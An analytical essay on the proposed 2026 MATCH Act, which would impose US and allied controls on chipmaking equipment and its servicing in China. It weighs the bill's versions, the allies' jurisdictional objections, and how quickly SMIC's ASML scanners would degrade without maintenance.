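Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, on 2 April 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a Senate version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), on 13 April. Its sponsors want to stop adversaries from buying "chokepoint" equipment that they cannot build, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce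 MATCH Act*.

Baumgartner's original bill would control both machines and factories. The machine controls would cover every immersion DUV scanner, whatever its overlay accuracy, as well as cryogenic etchers, cobalt deposition tools and the tools that make vertical connections through stacked chips. Officials would add any other machine that no Chinese company makes in high volume and at comparable quality. They would have to refuse licences to sell or service these machines anywhere in China.

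The factory controls go further because they apply to almost any item with a link to American technology. They cover plants in China that make advanced chips, and any plant that has ever belonged to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, YMTC, the memory maker CXMT or a Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment. Their affiliates and joint-venture partners count too. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026) notes that Hua Hong and CXMT would come under such restrictions for the first time.

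The bill defines "servicing" broadly to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training, troubleshooting and advice on adjusting a process, whether an engineer does the work in the factory or remotely. It restricts spare parts separately, as exports. Existing plants are exempt if a company from outside China and the other "countries of concern" owns and runs them, so Samsung could keep its memory factory in Xi'an supplied. The law would expire after five years.

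Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If one did not, American officials would have to impose US controls on its companies, either directly or by restricting what they may do with essential American components. This would extend the foreign direct product rule, under which Washington controls goods made abroad with American technology. The rule can apply to ASML because its light sources come from Cymer in California. The bill's definition also covers foreign products with any American content or a chip presumed to have been made with American technology, which would include nearly all modern machines.

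When the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill, Baumgartner offered a softer text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The main differences are these:

| | House bill as introduced | Senate bill | House substitute |
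|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | up to 90 days | up to 90 days | up to 60 days |
| Licences to export machines | denied | denied | presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing | denied | denied | required, but no clear policy of denial |
| Decision on allies' controls | all allies together | country by country | all allies together |

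Officials may grant the extension once, as a waiver, if they certify that it serves national security and that the ally is taking concrete steps. An ally with the waiver could take up to 240 days under the first two versions and 300 under the substitute. Allen had thought that only restrictions without notice could shut SMIC's plants, but every version gives at least five months' notice. The waiver clauses in all three also mention that China may use a delay to stockpile equipment.

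The change on servicing matters more than the longer deadline. A licence requirement is not a ban, and under the terms of December 2020 the Commerce Department approved $42 billion of sales to SMIC. The substitute is unclear about how strict officials should be. They must certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard", which could mean the presumption of denial that applies to exports, or merely that American and allied licences get equal treatment. Spare parts would remain under the tougher export controls either way, so an engineer might get permission to visit SMIC but not to bring the part that a scanner needs.

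The substitute also no longer names Huawei and Hua Hong. It would still cover their factories if they made advanced chips, as Hua Hong's may soon do. But Baumgartner's new text directs officials to General Prohibition 10, an existing US rule. The rule forbids anyone from servicing goods under American jurisdiction if they know the export rules have been violated in connection with those goods. This would give legal force to CNAS's argument about equipment that Chinese factories obtained or used unlawfully, though officials would have to show that the servicing company knew of the violation.

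### The defence bill

In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach three export-control measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, Congress's annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, but the two chambers still had to agree on a common text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions.

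Until November, the MATCH Act looked unlikely to become law, according to *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026). Then a scandal over the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China weakened Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had been an influential opponent of strict controls. On 27 November the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026).

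Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip measures for the defence bill on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists the MATCH Act among the three bills he approved. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), which relays a Politico report, mentions only limits on selling advanced chips to China. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed.

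Faisal also reports that negotiators had weakened the servicing rules, so that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted tools in China rather than face an outright ban. Allies would have 150 days to act. This version appears to combine the original bill's short deadline with the softer servicing rules in Baumgartner's substitute. The exact wording matters because a presumption of denial could make the permission nearly worthless. On 5 December Congress was still working to fold the measure into the defence bill and hoped to hold the final vote before its holiday recess, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

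### Whose law should apply?

葉 reports that the Dutch government regards the bill as an unacceptable extension of American jurisdiction. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, similarly complained that allies should agree on export controls through consultation rather than have one side impose them. The bill would require ASML to break service contracts with Chinese customers, even though those contracts are lawful in the Netherlands. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and JPMorgan estimates that the controls could cut the company's expected 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. Reiners adds that China might retaliate against the Netherlands, and that European governments do not share Washington's interest in holding back Chinese AI.

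The sponsors reply that unilateral controls would come only after diplomacy had failed. The Senate bill calls a negotiated agreement "the best and most sustainable path", and before acting alone, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomatic channels and that more delay would harm national security. They could lift the American controls once an ally adopted equivalent ones. The sponsors also present the bill as a matter of fairness, since American toolmakers already face restrictions that their foreign competitors do not. CNAS adds that each ally is reluctant to give up Chinese sales first, so a common deadline may achieve what separate talks have not. It accepts that this approach would do diplomatic damage, but thinks the damage justified.

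CNAS also concedes that the allies have a fair complaint: the United States has been asking them to give up sales in China while letting American companies sell some advanced AI chips there. The defence bill could partly address this complaint, because another of the three measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

However, neither the diplomatic safeguards nor the softer servicing rule settles the dispute over jurisdiction. An ally can avoid American controls only by adopting controls with the same practical effect, so it could choose the legal method but would have little choice of policy. The softer rule may let ASML keep more of its business, but a Dutch company would still need Washington's permission to repair a Dutch machine in China. Reiners points out that the White House would have discretion over how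 strictly to enforce the law, and a European official told 葉's sources that the White House had described the bill as Congress's initiative. Even if the bill passes, ASML's ability to service SMIC's scanners could therefore change from one administration to the next.

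## Would ending service stop the machines?

Without service from ASML, SMIC's immersion scanners would probably get worse before they stopped working. Some parts wear out on a fairly predictable schedule, and others slowly drift out of adjustment. How soon SMIC's output fell would depend on how many spare parts the company had and how much of ASML's service work its own engineers could take over.

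### What keeps a scanner running

The light source wears out fastest. It is a laser that fires thousands of pulses a second by passing an electric discharge through a chamber of gas containing argon and fluorine. The discharge erodes the electrodes and spoils the gas, and the intense light damages nearby optics. Technicians routinely refill the gas and replace larger parts as modules, chiefly the chamber and the line-narrowing module, which keeps the light close to a single wavelength. *Next-generation ArF laser technologies for multiple-patterning immersion lithography supporting leading edge processes* describes improvements that raised the chamber's life from 60 billion pulses to 70 billion, and the line-narrowing module's from 60 billion to 110 billion.

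The rest of the machine wears more slowly but is harder to repair. The German company Zeiss makes the projection lens, which changes slightly with heat and years of exposure, so engineers have to measure and correct it. A moving stage carries the wafer under the lens while sensors track its position to within a fraction of a nanometre. A hood around the bottom of the lens holds the film of purified water in place, and a bubble or stray particle in that water can cause a defect in the printed pattern. Software coordinates all of this and needs changes when the factory changes its process.

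Chinese factories can do everyday maintenance themselves, according to 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). They still depend heavily on ASML to calibrate the core modules, trace difficult faults, and repair or replace major parts. ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, has said that the company can service most of its machines in China, but not with American spare parts that fall under export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*.

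### Why advanced chips would suffer first

A scanner can keep printing wafers after it has become too inaccurate for 7 nm work. Making 7 nm chips without EUV takes more masks, and each extra mask adds a chance of misplacing a pattern. One published comparison, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimates that a 7 nm process without EUV needs about 19 multi-patterning masks up to the second metal layer, compared with about 10 for a TSMC process that uses EUV.

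A simplified example shows how quickly the losses grow. Suppose that alignment errors follow a bell curve and that a chip survives any error of up to three standard deviations. About 0.27 per cent of placements then fall outside the limit. If wear widens the spread by half, the same limit is only two standard deviations away, and about 4.55 per cent fall outside it. With 19 masks, the share of chips that survive is:

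- before the wear: 0.9973^19, or about 95 per cent
- after the wear: 0.9545^19, or about 41 per cent

A simpler chip with four such masks would fall from 99 to 83 per cent. The actual numbers would differ, because errors on different masks are not fully independent and some misplaced patterns do no harm. But a fault that is tolerable on an ordinary production line might make a 7 nm line uneconomic.

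Factories can partly compensate for this. They measure the alignment on each batch of wafers and feed corrections back to the scanner, which removes steady errors but not the random ones that a worn stage or sensor causes. They can also reserve their best scanners for the critical layers and use the others for the upper wiring, where a single exposure is enough.

### The six-month estimate

CNAS and the American Enterprise Institute both say that the scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months. CNAS credits the figure to an unnamed "semiconductor manufacturing expert", and the institute's only source for it is the CNAS article, so there is only one estimate. CNAS also says that a cutoff would "significantly degrade" the Chinese fleet in a year, but it doesn't give a source or say how much output China would lose.

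The laser's service schedule is an independent check on the six-month figure. Cymer (2017), the ASML subsidiary that makes many of these lasers, said its older immersion models needed service every 30 billion pulses, or every seven to eight months in a busy factory. A new chamber design extended the interval to 40 billion pulses, or nine to eleven months at the same rate of use. Six months is therefore a little shorter than the laser's service interval, though other parts of the scanner may need service sooner.

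The same schedule gives some support to CNAS's one-year claim. Factories service their lasers at different times, so if service ended suddenly, about half would come due within five or six months and nearly all within eleven. Without spare parts, many scanners would be running on overdue lasers by the end of the first year. However, factories replace parts early to avoid unplanned stoppages, so lasers can keep working past their service dates. Wear also depends mainly on how many pulses a laser fires, so a lightly used scanner would last longer.

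Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, made a stronger claim in *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee. He said that China "likely could not" keep operating its DUV machines without ASML. Later in the testimony, he said only that servicing restrictions would probably cause China's advanced production to degrade. He offered no data for the first claim, and the second fits the engineering better.

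Nobody has tested either claim on ASML's scanners. After Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government might let ASML's service licences lapse, *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China*, an August 2024 item on Tom's Hardware's forum, warned that advanced scanners in China might become inoperable in 2025. Data Center Dynamics concluded that SMIC and Huawei would no longer be able to produce cutting-edge chips. Both predictions assumed a cutoff that did not happen. In November 2025 McGuire testified that companies from allied countries still had staff on site at SMIC and Huawei plants, and in November 2026 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水：就算撤走DUV工程师，中国晶圆厂照样转* described a cutoff as still under discussion. The scanners' continued operation in 2025 is therefore not evidence of how long they would last without ASML.

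### What happened when American companies withdrew

The closest precedents involve American equipment. YMTC dropped a flash memory product with 232 layers of storage cells after its American suppliers withdrew in October 2022, but by 2023 it was preparing to resume advanced production.

YMTC's case shows that a service ban can do damage quickly and that a well-funded company can recover. But YMTC was never fully cut off. A congressional investigation that McGuire cites found that YMTC was among the top thirty customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. Over those years, ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, more than tripled their revenue from Chinese companies that American firms could not sell to.

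A Chinese factory that lost service on its lithography machines would have fewer ways to recover than YMTC had. Making flash memory with many layers depends heavily on etching and deposition, and YMTC could turn to Japanese and Chinese suppliers for those machines. Nikon, the only alternative to ASML for immersion scanners, sold 11 of them in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next, Tom's Hardware reports. A coordinated ban would also cover Nikon.

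Fujian Jinhua, a memory start-up, did much worse after the United States put it on the Entity List in October 2018. American suppliers withdrew, and the company "nearly went out of business", in McGuire's words. Unlike SMIC, it had not yet reached mass production, so it had neither a proven process nor much experience running its machines. Its case is better evidence that a cutoff can stop a new factory from opening than that it can close an established one.

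SMIC's experience since October 2022 is more relevant. McGuire says that SMIC South, the subsidiary that runs China's largest 7 nm line, is completely cut off from American technology but has continued to operate, expand and improve its yields. He attributes this to machines and maintenance from allied countries, which is his main reason for wanting to end both. SMIC's progress is also consistent with the opposite argument, that Chinese engineers learned to maintain the American machines themselves. Since SMIC had both kinds of help, its record cannot show how much each contributed.

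### Could China replace ASML's service?

ASML's current chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said at an event in November 2026 that if ASML left, somebody would immediately start servicing its machines under another brand, according to *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转* (王, 2026). He added that some of ASML's peers had already lost access to their machines in China and that the factories were still running. Fouquet has a commercial interest in this argument, but he also knows the machines better than his critics do. However, he did not claim that a newcomer could keep them accurate enough for 7 nm chips.

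Spare parts could keep SMIC's scanners running for a considerable time. At half speed, two dozen scanners could handle all of China's present 7 nm output. If each needed a laser service every ten months, SMIC would use about 29 sets of laser parts a year, and a stock of 100 sets would last more than three years. No public source gives the number of sets it holds. Laser parts are the easiest to stockpile because they wear predictably, whereas a factory cannot easily predict which stage motor, sensor or circuit board will fail.

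SMIC's engineers could also take parts from similar scanners, which are common in China. 虎嗅网 reports that the country has imported 343 immersion machines, about 270 of them from ASML's NXT:1980i family, though it warns that these figures count imports, not machines still in use. But many of these scanners belong to other companies that need them, and their parts are worn too. Engineers must also recalibrate a stage or optical module after moving it to another machine, and that kind of work still depends on ASML.

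Independent repair firms could take on some of this work, especially if they hired people with experience of ASML's machines. Older scanners can last a long time when parts are available. ASML says that about 95 per cent of its PAS 5500 machines, or some 1,800, are still in use, and it credits refurbishment for this. But the PAS 5500 is much simpler and does not use immersion, and ASML itself supports it, so it is only a rough guide to how well an outside firm could maintain a scanner making 7 nm chips.

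These substitutes make a sudden shutdown unlikely. More plausibly, the machines would gradually lose accuracy and working hours, and the losses would grow as stocks of good parts ran down. Based on the laser schedule, this decline could begin within a year at a factory with few spares, but could take several years to begin at SMIC.

### How close are Chinese scanners?

A cutoff would matter less if China could replace the machines as they wore out. The state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna has begun making immersion scanners, according to one unnamed source in a Reuters report that Tom's Hardware relays. Its planned first customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. It plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML expects to ship about 130 in 2026.

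These machines are also less capable than ASML's. Since September 2025, SMIC has been testing a scanner from Yuliangsheng, whose engineers Aishengna is thought to have absorbed. The scanner is rated for 28 nm chips, with hopes of reaching 7 nm through multi-patterning, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking*. In October 2026, Chiu judged that China's immersion scanners were not yet ready for production. 快科技 says that an older company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, started mass production of a 28 nm scanner in 2026. This deserves caution because a shareholder of the company claimed in late 2023 that it had developed such a machine, then later retracted the claim.

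In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to have a commercially viable scanner for 7 nm chips between 2032 and 2038, with a median of 2035. China also lags in the materials and parts that scanners need. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese suppliers hold less than 1 per cent of the market for immersion photoresist, the light-sensitive coating. The Chinese company RSLaser has a prototype laser meant for 90 nm and 65 nm machines, generations behind what a 28 nm immersion scanner needs. The lag in lasers would also make it harder to keep China's existing ASML scanners running, because making new laser parts for them would take similar skills.

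### Would a cutoff speed up Chinese toolmaking?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the MATCH Act would accelerate China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Fouquet says that once Chinese factories learn to maintain the scanners without ASML, they will keep that skill even if Washington later relaxes its policy. Washington could therefore lose its leverage by ending service.

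CNAS replies that China has sought independence in chipmaking for more than a decade and that new restrictions will not change that goal. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* likewise finds that China's ambition to do without foreign chipmaking equipment predates the wider American controls. CNAS adds that China has a limited number of skilled lithography engineers, so those who kept old scanners running could not also design new ones. If foreign servicing helps China build its own scanners, as Chiu argues, a cutoff would slow that work.

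The history shows that China would pursue its own scanners with or without a cutoff, though not necessarily at the same speed. A factory that can get ASML's machines and engineers has little reason to risk its production on an unproven Chinese scanner. If it lost them, it would have to use the Chinese machine despite its faults and help fix them, which would give Chinese toolmakers experience they need. CNAS's point about engineers is strongest in the first few years, before China can train more. A cutoff could delay Chinese scanners at first and increase demand for them later, but no source has measured either effect.

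### Costs outside SMIC

ASML would lose a steady source of income. According to 虎嗅网, its servicing and upgrade business brought in €3.289 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 28 per cent of its revenue, and China accounted for 23 per cent of its sales of new systems. Those figures don't show how much of the service income came from China. If it were a fifth, close to China's expected share of ASML's total sales for 2026, it would be about €2.6 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Bank of America estimated that a full ban on both immersion sales and servicing would cut ASML's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent and its operating profit by 16 to 17 per cent. ASML could survive that, and strong demand elsewhere might absorb the unsold scanners, but it could not move its service work to other customers because the machines are in China.

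Fortune (2023) warned that restrictions on DUV equipment could affect general-purpose chips unless the restrictions were highly targeted, and the same is true of ending service. China made 34 per cent of the world's chips at 28 nm and older nodes in 2023, and McGuire cites a projection of 47 per cent for 2027. Older processes tolerate more misalignment, so their scanners could run longer without expert help. But if spare parts ran short, the Chinese government might direct them to AI chip production and leave the lines that make ordinary chips without them.

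Memory could be affected as well. CXMT, which uses multi-patterning for its newer chips, may reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to the level of the American company Micron. Tom's Hardware reports that contract prices for the kind of memory CXMT makes nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026. Ending service on CXMT's scanners could raise prices for buyers outside China. Supporters could avoid much of this by limiting a cutoff to factories that make advanced processors, but that would create more opportunities to divert parts. McGuire would not want such a narrow limit, because he regards China's growing share of ordinary chips as a threat in itself.

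China would probably retaliate if service ended. It refines most of the world's rare earths, which are used in the magnets of precision motors, and it tightened export controls on them in 2025. CNAS considers retaliation inevitable, and the American Enterprise Institute considers it likely. CNAS calls the costs to allied companies modest compared with the consequences of Chinese superiority in AI, but it doesn't estimate the damage from retaliation or how many AI chips a cutoff would keep China from making.
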